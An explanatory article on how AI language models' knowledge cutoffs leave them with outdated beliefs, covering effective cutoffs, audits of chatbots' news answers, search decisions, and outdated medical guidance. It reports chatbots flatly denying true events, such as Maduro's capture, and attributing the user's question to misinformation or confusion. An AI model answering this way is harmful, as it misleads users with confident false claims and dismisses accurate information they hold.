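# Knowledge cutoffs and outdated world models as a source of unforeseen AI harms

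## Knowledge cutoffs and how a model's beliefs go out of date

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do agents that write code, browse websites and operate other software. A model learns about the world from an enormous collection of documents that ends on some date. The maker states this date as the model's knowledge cutoff, and the training data contains little or nothing from after it. People then use the model for months or years, while governments change, courts overturn rulings and software companies rename functions. The model still answers based on its training documents. Many of the resulting errors are trivial, but some lead to bad advice, faulty code or damage to computer systems.

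### How training fixes what a model knows

In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that does come next and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make that word slightly more probable. Facts enter the weights as a by-product, because a model must have learned the governor's name to complete the sentence "The governor of Pennsylvania is". Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the result is an approximation of how language tends to continue, not a table of stored answers. Nothing in it marks a given fact "as of 2022". A second stage, fine-tuning, adjusts the same weights using sample answers and human ratings. The maker then freezes the weights, and nothing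 a user types afterwards changes them.

The weights thus hold a world model, meaning everything the model treats as true about how things are and how they work, including what it never states. Here, "belief" means one item in that world model and implies nothing about consciousness.

Newer information can reach the model only through its context, the text it processes while working. The operator, the company that runs the product, can supply a system prompt, a set of instructions and facts that comes before the user's first message. Software can add documents to the context from a search or a database, which engineers call retrieval. Tools also add their results, such as the output of a program the model has just run. Even today's date must be supplied this way, and without it a model can only guess the year.

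Two products that run on the same model can differ in what they get right about the present, because a system prompt can supply facts from after the model's cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app, for a model with a November 2024 cutoff, contained a sentence on Donald Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025. The sentence did not change the model's weights, so a developer who connected to the model directly, without that prompt, got a model that lacked the update.

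### From the last document to retirement

A model is already out of date when it is released. Brave's *API glossary* attributes the delay to the months needed for training, fine-tuning and safety testing. For some models the gap is much longer. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists a cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of May 19, 2026, so the model's knowledge was about 16 months old at release. The gap can be this long even for a leading model; Google's release notes presented Gemini 3.5 Flash as the company's most intelligent model for sustained agentic and coding work. According to Google, the earlier Gemini 2.5 generation has the same cutoff, so a newer version does not necessarily have newer knowledge.

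OpenAI and Anthropic have recently kept the gap between cutoff and release shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* dates the model's launch on Amazon's cloud service to September 8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for its newer models, and its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) records their releases in September and October. The cutoffs of Google's smaller models are less clear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* both give March 2026 but add that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

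The ages in this table run from the end of the cutoff month to the release, rounded to whole months.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Age at release | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | May 19, 2026 | 16 months | Google Cloud |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 months | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | March 2026 (some domains January 2025) | July 21, 2026 | 4 months (some domains 18) | Google DeepMind, Google |
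| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (some domains January 2025) | September 2, 2026 | 5 months (some domains 19) | Google DeepMind, Google |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 8, 2026 (Amazon's cloud) | 4 months | OpenAI, AWS |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months | Anthropic, Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic, Anthropic |

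A model's knowledge keeps getting older after release. Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude Fable 5 available until at least June 9, 2027, and AWS to keeping GPT-6 Astra available until at least September 8, 2027. By those dates, each model's knowledge will be more than 16 months old. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1, 2026, about 23 months after its June 2024 cutoff. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have no retirement date.

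When a provider retires a model, the knowledge of a product built on it can also change without any action by the product's developer. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, records that Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1, 2026. An application that still requests the old model by name now gets one whose stated cutoff is 14 months later.

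### Why the stated date and the real one differ

A model's stated cutoff is a single date for all subjects. Its effective cutoff for a given subject is the date up to which its knowledge of that subject extends, which is often earlier.

One reason a model's beliefs can be out of date is that people take time to write about events. The software company Taskade explains in its glossary that training data contains little about the last months before the cutoff compared with years that people have discussed at length. If a minister leaves office three weeks before the cutoff, the data may include a few hundred articles about the successor and hundreds of thousands of pages that name the predecessor. A model trained to predict typical text is likely to favor the old name.

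The other cause is how makers collect web pages. They rely heavily on crawls, which are bulk copies of the web made by automated programs. A crawl from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has updated since 2019, along with old copies of pages that have since changed elsewhere. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues traced the problem in *Dated Data* (2024), which coined the term "effective cutoff". They also found that the filters meant to remove duplicates miss many near-identical versions of the same text, so several old versions of an article can outweigh the latest one.

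Their method works without access to the training data. Ai2, the institute that makes the Olmo models, describes the steps: the researchers assembled successive versions of the same documents, fed them to Olmo and other models, and measured the perplexity of each version. Perplexity expresses how unexpected a text is for a model. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wordᵢ | the words before it) ),

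where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. A model that has mostly seen the 2021 version of an article will tend to have its lowest perplexity on that version, and the figure rises for later ones, whatever date the maker states. In many cases, Ai2 reports, the effective cutoff turned out to be much older than the claimed one.

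The study dates from 2024, but the makers' own documents show that the gap persists in newer models. Anthropic distinguishes the end of the training data from a "reliable" knowledge cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the data, while the comparison table on the Claude Fable 5 page lists a cutoff of February 2025, five months earlier. Google DeepMind's warning about Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite implies a gap of 14 months in some domains, which the company does not name. An earlier version of the document containing that warning gave a cutoff of March 2026 with no warning.

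A model can also have information about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues concluded that researchers who test AI forecasts cannot safely assume otherwise. Makers publish the date to tell users when answers become unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Some makers' dates may cover only the first stage of training, so human ratings gathered afterward can add a little newer information. Others, such as the French company Mistral, give no date for some models. In one trial, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When a system prompt told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, November 15. Paleka and colleagues add that the press had already discussed a November visit in October, so the model may have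 guessed. They accept only the release date as a firm limit, because the weights don't change after it, though a system prompt can still add later facts.

A model that knows less than its stated cutoff date implies can harm people who rely on its advice, because a user who reads that the cutoff is March 2026 has no reason to doubt an answer about 2025. Any knowledge past the stated date is a bonus for these users.

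### Changed facts, stale beliefs and confabulations

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, give an exact definition of a fact that has changed. They treat a fact as a question whose right answer depends on the date, such as who coaches a certain team. Write a(f, t) for the right answer to question f at time t, and c for the model's cutoff. The fact has changed for that model if

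a(f, c) ≠ a(f, now).

Whether a fact counts as changed depends on when the model's data ends. If a governor took office in January 2023, that is a changed fact for a model whose data ends in 2022 but not for one whose data ends in 2024. The definition concerns only the state of the world, so a fact can count as changed whatever the model answers. It compares only two moments, so an official who resigned and returned to the same post between them does not count.

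To apply the definition, Elbadry and colleagues assembled 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies. They took the answers from a copy of Wikidata, a public database, dated April 27, 2026. These facts are unusually clear-cut because each has one right name at a given time and a known date of change. Medical guidance and software change less neatly, but the definition still fits any question with one right answer at a given date.

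The oldest of the six models tested, Meta's Llama 2, has a cutoff of September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it answered Wolf. Tom Wolf was governor when the training data ended, but Josh Shapiro succeeded him in January 2023. The answer is a stale belief, one that was true when the training data was written and is now false. When asked who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the same model answered Bilić. The coach was Jelavić. Bilić is not in the recorded list of the club's coaches, so this answer is a confabulation, an invention that was never true.

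Some of a model's beliefs are already out of date at its cutoff. Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left the club in December 2020, almost two years before the model's data ended. It also named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the right answer was Sharp. The Dynabook case falls outside the formal definition because the fact did not change after the cutoff. Sharp was the right answer then and still is. Replacing c with the effective cutoff for the subject makes the definition cover at least some of these cases.

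Stale beliefs are harder to catch by checking sources than confabulations are, though common classifications of AI errors count both as fabrication. A reader who looks for Bilić in any record of Lokomotiva's coaches, old or new, will find nothing. But thousands of genuine pages call Wolf governor, so a reader who looks him up will discover the error only if one of those pages is recent enough. The wording of the answer doesn't help the reader either, since Elbadry and colleagues found that models give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones, even where the model's internal activity differs.

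### What the deployed system can still find out

The academic publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both warn authors that some models have learned only from material up to a certain date and so give an incomplete picture. Lin objects that this confuses the model with the system around it, since a deployed product may search the web before it answers. For Lin, the useful questions are whether it does so and how anyone verifies the key claims. The objection is sound but limited. Despite its 16-month knowledge gap, Gemini 3.5 Flash can use Google search, according to Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, and current Claude models can use a web search tool.

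But access to a search tool doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are current. Anthropic notes that an organization's administrator can turn web search off. Even when it is on, the model may answer from its weights, rely on its training over the page it finds, or find a page as old as its training data. The cutoff limits the knowledge in the weights, but how current the whole system's information is depends on each of these steps.

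An outdated belief does harm when someone acts on it. Suppose that in 2024 an agent running on Llama 2 has to serve a legal notice on the governor of Pennsylvania before a deadline, and it addresses the notice to Tom Wolf. A clerk oversees the agent and must first approve its plan, relying partly on the agent's own description of it. If the clerk remembers that Josh Shapiro took office in 2023, the notice goes to the right person. If the agent warns that its list of officeholders may be old and the clerk approves the plan anyway, the clerk has accepted the risk of missing the deadline. The harm is unforeseen when both expect the notice to reach the governor. The clerk may know the model's published cutoff date, but the date does not show which of the model's many beliefs have since become false, and the agent's confident wording gives the clerk no reason to check this name in particular.

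## Chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the technology magazine Wired asked four AI products why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. News organizations had already reported the raid. Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because most people use those, and also asked Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers.

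ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes its reply, which said "That didn't happen" and asserted that Maduro was still in power. The reply attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines, social media misinformation, and a mix-up between sanctions or criminal charges and military action. Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". It added that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

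Claude first replied that it had no information about such an event, then searched the web and corrected itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Gemini did not make the mistake either.

### How a chatbot decides whether to search

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, when Maduro was president. Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with such a cutoff. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article for the Columbia Journalism Review. The center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. The center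 concluded that the system is inconsistent in deciding when to search.

Marcus got a correct answer even sooner, a couple of hours after reading about Wired's results, and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem. Both accounts may be right, since a patch could work by making a search more likely. Any patch may also have been incomplete. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, published a long exchange in April in which ChatGPT still disputed the capture, though one conversation doesn't show how common this was.

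Searching costs money and delays the answer, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Many platforms use automated routing, which picks up signals from the prompt and its context, and CJR notes that the companies do not disclose how it works. In other products the model itself decides whether to call a search tool. Either way, ChatGPT's denial probably came about in roughly these steps:

1. The question arrived without a word such as "today" or "latest" to mark it as news.
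2. It presupposed an invasion that was absent from the model's training data. Either the event was new or the premise was false, and the training data, in which Maduro was president, favored the second reading.
3. A model can usually correct a false premise from memory, so the system ran no search.
4. The context therefore contained nothing newer than the weights, and the model produced an answer consistent with them, including reasons why a user might believe otherwise.

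The belief that needed checking thus also made a check look unnecessary. As a simplified rule, a system should search when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the answer from the weights is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong answer and c is the cost of a search. If the estimate of p comes from the same model, a confident stale belief makes it too low, and the rule recommends no search in the very cases where one would help most.

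Perplexity attributed its failure to a different cause. Its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so had used less computing power on it. This kind of routing error can produce an outdated answer regardless of what the model learned in training.

CJR objects to the word "expected" because it leaves users to guess when a chatbot has failed to search. OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT will choose to search based on the question, so CJR argues that the product is defective if it fails to search on a plain question about current events. The objection is persuasive because users cannot see the signals that determine whether ChatGPT searches.

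### How often models fail to search

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) measured how much a model's decision to search depends on wording. The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, and 200 general-knowledge questions, then gave both sets to five commercial models, which could use their makers' search tools. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 percent of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general-knowledge questions, which is close to ideal.

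But 58 percent of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", and almost none of the general ones did. To see whether the models were reacting to these cues, the researchers used a score that runs from −1 to 1:

score = (aware − unaware) / number of news questions.

An answer counts as "aware" if the model searched and got it right. It counts as "unaware" if the model did not search, unless it answered correctly for the right reason. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on questions that, like Wired's, had none.

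Mistral Small searched on only 20 percent of the news questions, but it answered correctly 38 of the 39 times it did. The low search rate may be partly due to the researchers' prompt, which told models to search only for current information or obscure facts. Grok 4 Fast received the same instruction and still searched, while GPT-5 mini did not receive it because of a fault in the test software. The models are small and the test ran each question only once, so the results are more informative about the effect of wording than about how the products rank.

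Models also seem to search less on familiar subjects. In *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), ten models with the same search tool answered 4,097 questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5 percent of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on 99.8 percent. The models searched more often for town and city services than for federal ones, with gaps of 23 to 62 percentage points. Local government probably takes up less of the training data, so a model has less to answer from. But federal rules change too, and a model trained heavily on an old rule may never search for the new one. Frequent searching did not guarantee accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 got 51 percent of the questions right, compared with 62 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 93 percent for people with a search engine and unlimited time.

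In all these tests, the question names the thing to look up. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) examined requests that depend on a recent event without mentioning it. They collected deaths of public figures and ends of terms of office from February to June 2026, after the stated cutoffs of the eight models they tested. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on March 5. The direct question was whether he was alive, and the indirect one was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a book.

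Write C(q; K) for the set of people who qualify for request q, given what is known at the time, K. The researchers chose requests for which a person x satisfied

x ∈ C(q; K_old) and x ∉ C(q; K_new).

They kept a request for a given model only if the model recommended x all three times with search switched off. If the same model then left x out when it could search, it had most likely found the change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about deaths when all models used the same search tool. "Effort" is how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

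| Model | Direct question, high effort | Indirect request, low effort | Indirect request, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0 | 26.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 35.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 31.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| MiMo V2.5-Pro | 100.0 | no final answers | 78.0 |
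| GLM-5.1 | 100.0 | 66.5 | 86.5 |

The models could find the deaths by searching, but often they did not search. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68 percent of the indirect requests at low effort and on 23 percent at high effort. When it ran two or more searches, it was right nearly 80 percent of the time, about as often as the other models. Extra reasoning helped mainly by prompting searches. Across seven models, failures without a relevant search fell by 28.9 points on average, and accuracy rose by 28.1.

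The gap was smaller for people who had left office than for people who had died. With the makers' own search tools, the median drop from direct to indirect accuracy at high effort was 15 points for departures from office and 27.5 for deaths. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely.

Wired's question named the event, so it was closer to the direct questions, which newer models answer almost perfectly at high effort. Flat denials like ChatGPT's have therefore probably become rarer. When an assistant recommends a dead author for a foreword, the mistake is less visible because nothing in the exchange mentions the author's death.

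Making the model verify everything would be difficult because, as Phukan and colleagues point out, an answer rarely includes the assumptions behind it. A model that recommends a speaker, for example, does not add that the speaker is alive. It would first have to list such assumptions and then check each one for every candidate, including the replacements for those it rejects. More searching can also do harm. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search improves accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models worse at abstaining on questions that have none.

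Searching also doesn't help if the model doesn't read the results. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), the model gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to choose the right page from a search menu, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the right page was already in its context, it endorsed none.

### "No information" and "did not happen"

Neither ChatGPT's nor Claude's training data contained any report of the raid, so "I have no information on this" would have been a correct answer. "This did not happen" assumes that the data would contain a report if the raid had occurred. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, under which anything the records don't list is treated as false. An airline can safely apply it to its own timetable, which lists every flight, but a model can't apply it to events after its cutoff, because its training data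 doesn't cover them.

Probability theory makes the difference exact. Write X for the event and N for the absence of any report in the training data. Then

odds(X given N) = odds(X) × P(N given X) / P(N given not X).

If the US had invaded Venezuela in 2019, the training data would be full of reports about it. P(N given X) is therefore close to zero, and the absence of reports is strong evidence that there was no invasion. For an event after the end of the data, N is certain whether or not the event took place, so the fraction equals 1 and the absence of reports isn't evidence either way. A model may still judge the capture of a president improbable because such captures are rare. But the missing reports don't justify a denial, and a user's question about the capture is some evidence that it took place.

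Perplexity's reply mixed a dated statement with an undated one. Maduro was indeed president "as of late 2025," but the denial that an invasion had taken place was a claim about January 2026, which information from late 2025 could not support. CJR worries that such replies persuade people that someone has manipulated them when they have read accurate news.

Chatbots do have a good reason to challenge premises, because users often repeat false ones. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines.

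Chatbots that accept false claims too readily are also dangerous. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou in which four leading models answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary news questions correctly. When the researchers inserted one subtle falsehood into each question, accuracy fell to between 70 percent for Grok 4 and 19 percent for GPT-5. The underlying paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), reports that in 64 percent of cases the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise and invented details to match.

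Training a model to be more skeptical therefore makes it reject more true reports along with the false ones, and training it to be less skeptical makes it accept more of both. Without information newer than its training data, a model may be unable to tell whether a story about last night's events is true.

Admitting ignorance is better than denying the event, but it still leaves the user without an answer. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, Mistral Small had a search tool but didn't use it on 152 of 191 news questions, and it chose "not enough information" on 90 of those 152. Claude's answer to Wired was useful because Claude then searched.

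### Writing recent events into the system prompt

An operator can also put the missing news into the system prompt, as Anthropic did with Donald Trump's inauguration. The system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on August 9, has a longer notice about two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both on June 12 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1 after the government lifted the controls.

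The notice says that these events happened after Claude's training data ends, so Claude knows of them only from this text. It tells Claude to confirm the suspension if asked and not to deny that it happened. It also says that things may have changed since it was written, so Claude should check for newer information when it can search and otherwise refer the user to Anthropic's site.

Such a notice should work well for the events it lists, because it gives the model the fact before the user asks. However, it covers only what someone at the company thought to include. Anthropic could easily foresee questions about the suspension of its own models, but no prompt has room for every death, election and new regulation since the cutoff. A notice about Maduro would have been in place for Wired's test only if someone had written it within hours of the raid.

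Operators can instead give a general instruction. In the runs shown in the table above, Phukan and colleagues used a system prompt that stated the date and the model's cutoff and told the model to search before answering potentially time-sensitive questions. The large gaps between direct and indirect questions still appeared. A request for someone to write a foreword does not look time-sensitive, so the instruction is unlikely to make the model check who is still alive.

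Some consequences are even harder to foresee. Phukan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where to go on safari after a drought has driven the animals away from a famous reserve that is still open. A model that checks its assumptions would confirm that the reserve is open and recommend it. It could identify the problem with this advice only if it already had information about the drought.

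### Chatbots and the news at larger scale

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of chatbots' answers about the news in late May and early June 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

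That figure covers several kinds of significant problems, not just outdated answers. Sourcing problems, such as links that did not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31 percent of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, which pushed up the total. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent of answers, including invented quotations and misread sources as well as outdated facts. The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems but gives no separate percentage for it.

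Its examples are clear, though. Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. Copilot was asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections and described the 2024 vote instead of the one held a month before the question. The chatbots sometimes misrepresented a current source and sometimes used an old one.

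Half a year before the raid, the journalists had encountered the same tone as in ChatGPT's reply to Wired. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and listed "Possible Reasons for Your Confusion", including science fiction films. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Their mission began in June 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff that Google gives for that generation of Gemini, so a model can dismiss a true premise even when the event began before its cutoff.

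Assistants refused to answer only 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions, which included some on local topics. The EBU also cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots' non-response rate on news topics fell from 31 percent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as more of them gained web search. NewsGuard links the change to a rise in false answers.

Products have improved since then. Over two weeks in February 2026, the Stanford audit tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions, each based on that day's BBC reporting. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6 percent correctly, but the questions were multiple-choice, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8 percent came from failing to find relevant material and 32.7 percent from using a source on the same topic with different facts. When a chatbot retrieved the right source,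 it almost always answered correctly. However, it is unusually obvious that questions about the day's news require a search, so the audit provides little evidence about facts that changed months ago and that a model still treats as settled.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, scores this kind of error separately under "timeliness", which covers whether an answer is current and whether it allows for the model's information being old. For ten weeks, the charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. In a first analysis of 22 questions, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports many accurate answers, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. These errors matter most when the answer concerns a person's rights or entitlements.

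## Medical and legal answers overtaken by new guidance or law

Medical guidance changes gradually, as trials accumulate over years and guideline committees in different countries respond at different speeds. New laws have a start date, but the old rule still appears in decades of court decisions and textbooks. In both fields, a model can give an outdated answer years after the change, and someone may take a needless drug or give up a good legal case as a result.

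### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. For decades, doctors routinely prescribed them to heart attack survivors, often for life. The review *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* dates the supporting evidence to before hospitals routinely reopened blocked arteries soon after an attack. Today many survivors' hearts still pump normally. Doctors judge this by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle pumped out with each beat. A value of 50 percent or more counts as preserved, and 40 to 49 percent as mildly reduced.

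Some guidelines had weakened their recommendations by 2023. That year's European guideline gave its strongest recommendation only for patients with ejection fractions up to 40 percent and a weaker one for those above that. The American guideline for stable heart disease no longer recommended long-term beta-blockers for everyone, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), and advised doctors to review whether patients still needed them about a year after the heart attack.

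New trials then tested the drugs in patients who had received modern treatment. Jernberg (2026), who co-authored one of them, REDUCE-AMI, reviews these trials in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*. REDUCE-AMI, published in 2024, found that beta-blockers did not reduce deaths or new heart attacks in patients with a preserved ejection fraction. In 2025 the larger REBOOT trial also found no benefit. However, a joint analysis of two Scandinavian trials, BETAMI and DANBLOCK, found a 15 percent reduction in a broad mix of outcomes that included strokes and unplanned artery procedures. Researchers then pooled 17,801 patients with a preserved ejection fraction from five trials. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *Beta-Blockers Failed to Reduce Death, MI or HF* (2025), reports that the drugs did not reduce deaths, heart attacks or heart failure over a median of 3.6 years.

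Not all guidelines have changed. The 2025 American guideline for acute cases acknowledged REDUCE-AMI but left its recommendations unchanged. Australia replaced its 2016 guideline with a new one, which Brieger, Cullen and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Australian Clinical Guideline for Diagnosing and Managing Acute Coronary Syndromes 2025*. The limbic's *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* quotes it as advising doctors to "consider withholding beta-blockers" for patients with preserved heart function who have had their arteries reopened and receive the best other drugs. In March 2026, a South Korean trial reported results for stable patients who had taken beta-blockers for at least a year. Stopping was noninferior to continuing, meaning no worse by more than a margin set in advance (HealthDay, 2026).

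How much of this a model could have learned depends on its stated cutoff.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Newest of these findings before the cutoff | Findings after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 2023 guidelines | REDUCE-AMI and everything later |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | REDUCE-AMI | REBOOT and everything later |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | Pooled analysis of five trials | South Korean trial |
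| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | South Korean trial | None of these |

Suppose a woman had a heart attack two years ago, has an ejection fraction of 55 percent and no other heart problem, and asks whether to keep taking her beta-blocker. A model with GPT-4o's cutoff would probably tell her to continue because the drug lowers her risk of another attack, which was a common view in 2023. The later trials found no such benefit for patients like her, and the drug can cause tiredness and dizziness.

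Claims about what guidelines recommend and claims about whether a drug works can go out of date at different times. In January 2026, it was still broadly true that guidelines recommended beta-blockers after a heart attack, and *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (2026) described current guidelines that way. But the claim that beta-blockers protect patients with preserved heart function had already lost its support. Whether an answer is out of date therefore depends on the country and on whether the question is about the guideline or the drug's effect.

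A model that has learned only a headline about the change could also do harm, by wrongly telling patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction that they no longer need beta-blockers. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* covers an analysis of 1,885 such patients. Each year, 3.26 per 100 of those on beta-blockers died, had a heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 4.30 per 100 of the others. Jernberg adds that people with certain other conditions, such as angina or a fast irregular heartbeat, may also benefit.

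### How models answer when medical evidence has changed

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question and are often updated. They turned 16,501 reviews into questions with three possible answers: supported, refuted or not enough information. In 512 cases the verdict had changed between editions. The models had to answer using only the knowledge in their weights.

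On the 512 changed questions, the models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 percent of the time. DeepSeek V3 did so most often and OLMo 2 least. The researchers scored every model separately against the old and new verdicts. Six of the eight matched the old verdicts better, including two that had extra training on biomedical papers. The exceptions were OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3.

These percentages are weak evidence, because a model guessing at random among the three possible answers would choose the outdated one a third of the time. Some of the outdated answers may also reflect caution, since the most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. The models' explanations are stronger evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

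A 2014 review strongly supported giving probiotics to premature babies to prevent necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. The review's 2023 edition judged the evidence too uncertain and called for more large trials. Mistral 24B, released in January 2025, still recommended probiotics and cited the 2014 review. The citation was genuine, so looking it up would not have exposed the problem.

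*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, by Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), more clearly separates outdated knowledge from guessing. The researchers collected successive guidelines by the same organization on the same topic and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong options, and "I don't know". Fourteen models answered without search. The table shows results for five of them as percentages of all answers; the remaining answers were invalid.

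| Model | Current recommendation | Outdated recommendation | Either wrong option | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6 | 27.1 | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |

GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation about five times as often as the two wrong options combined, so its errors mostly reflected outdated knowledge rather than invention. GPT-4o gave fewer outdated answers mainly because it declined more than a third of the questions. The questions also named the year of the guideline, a hint that patients would usually leave out, so models may do worse in ordinary use.

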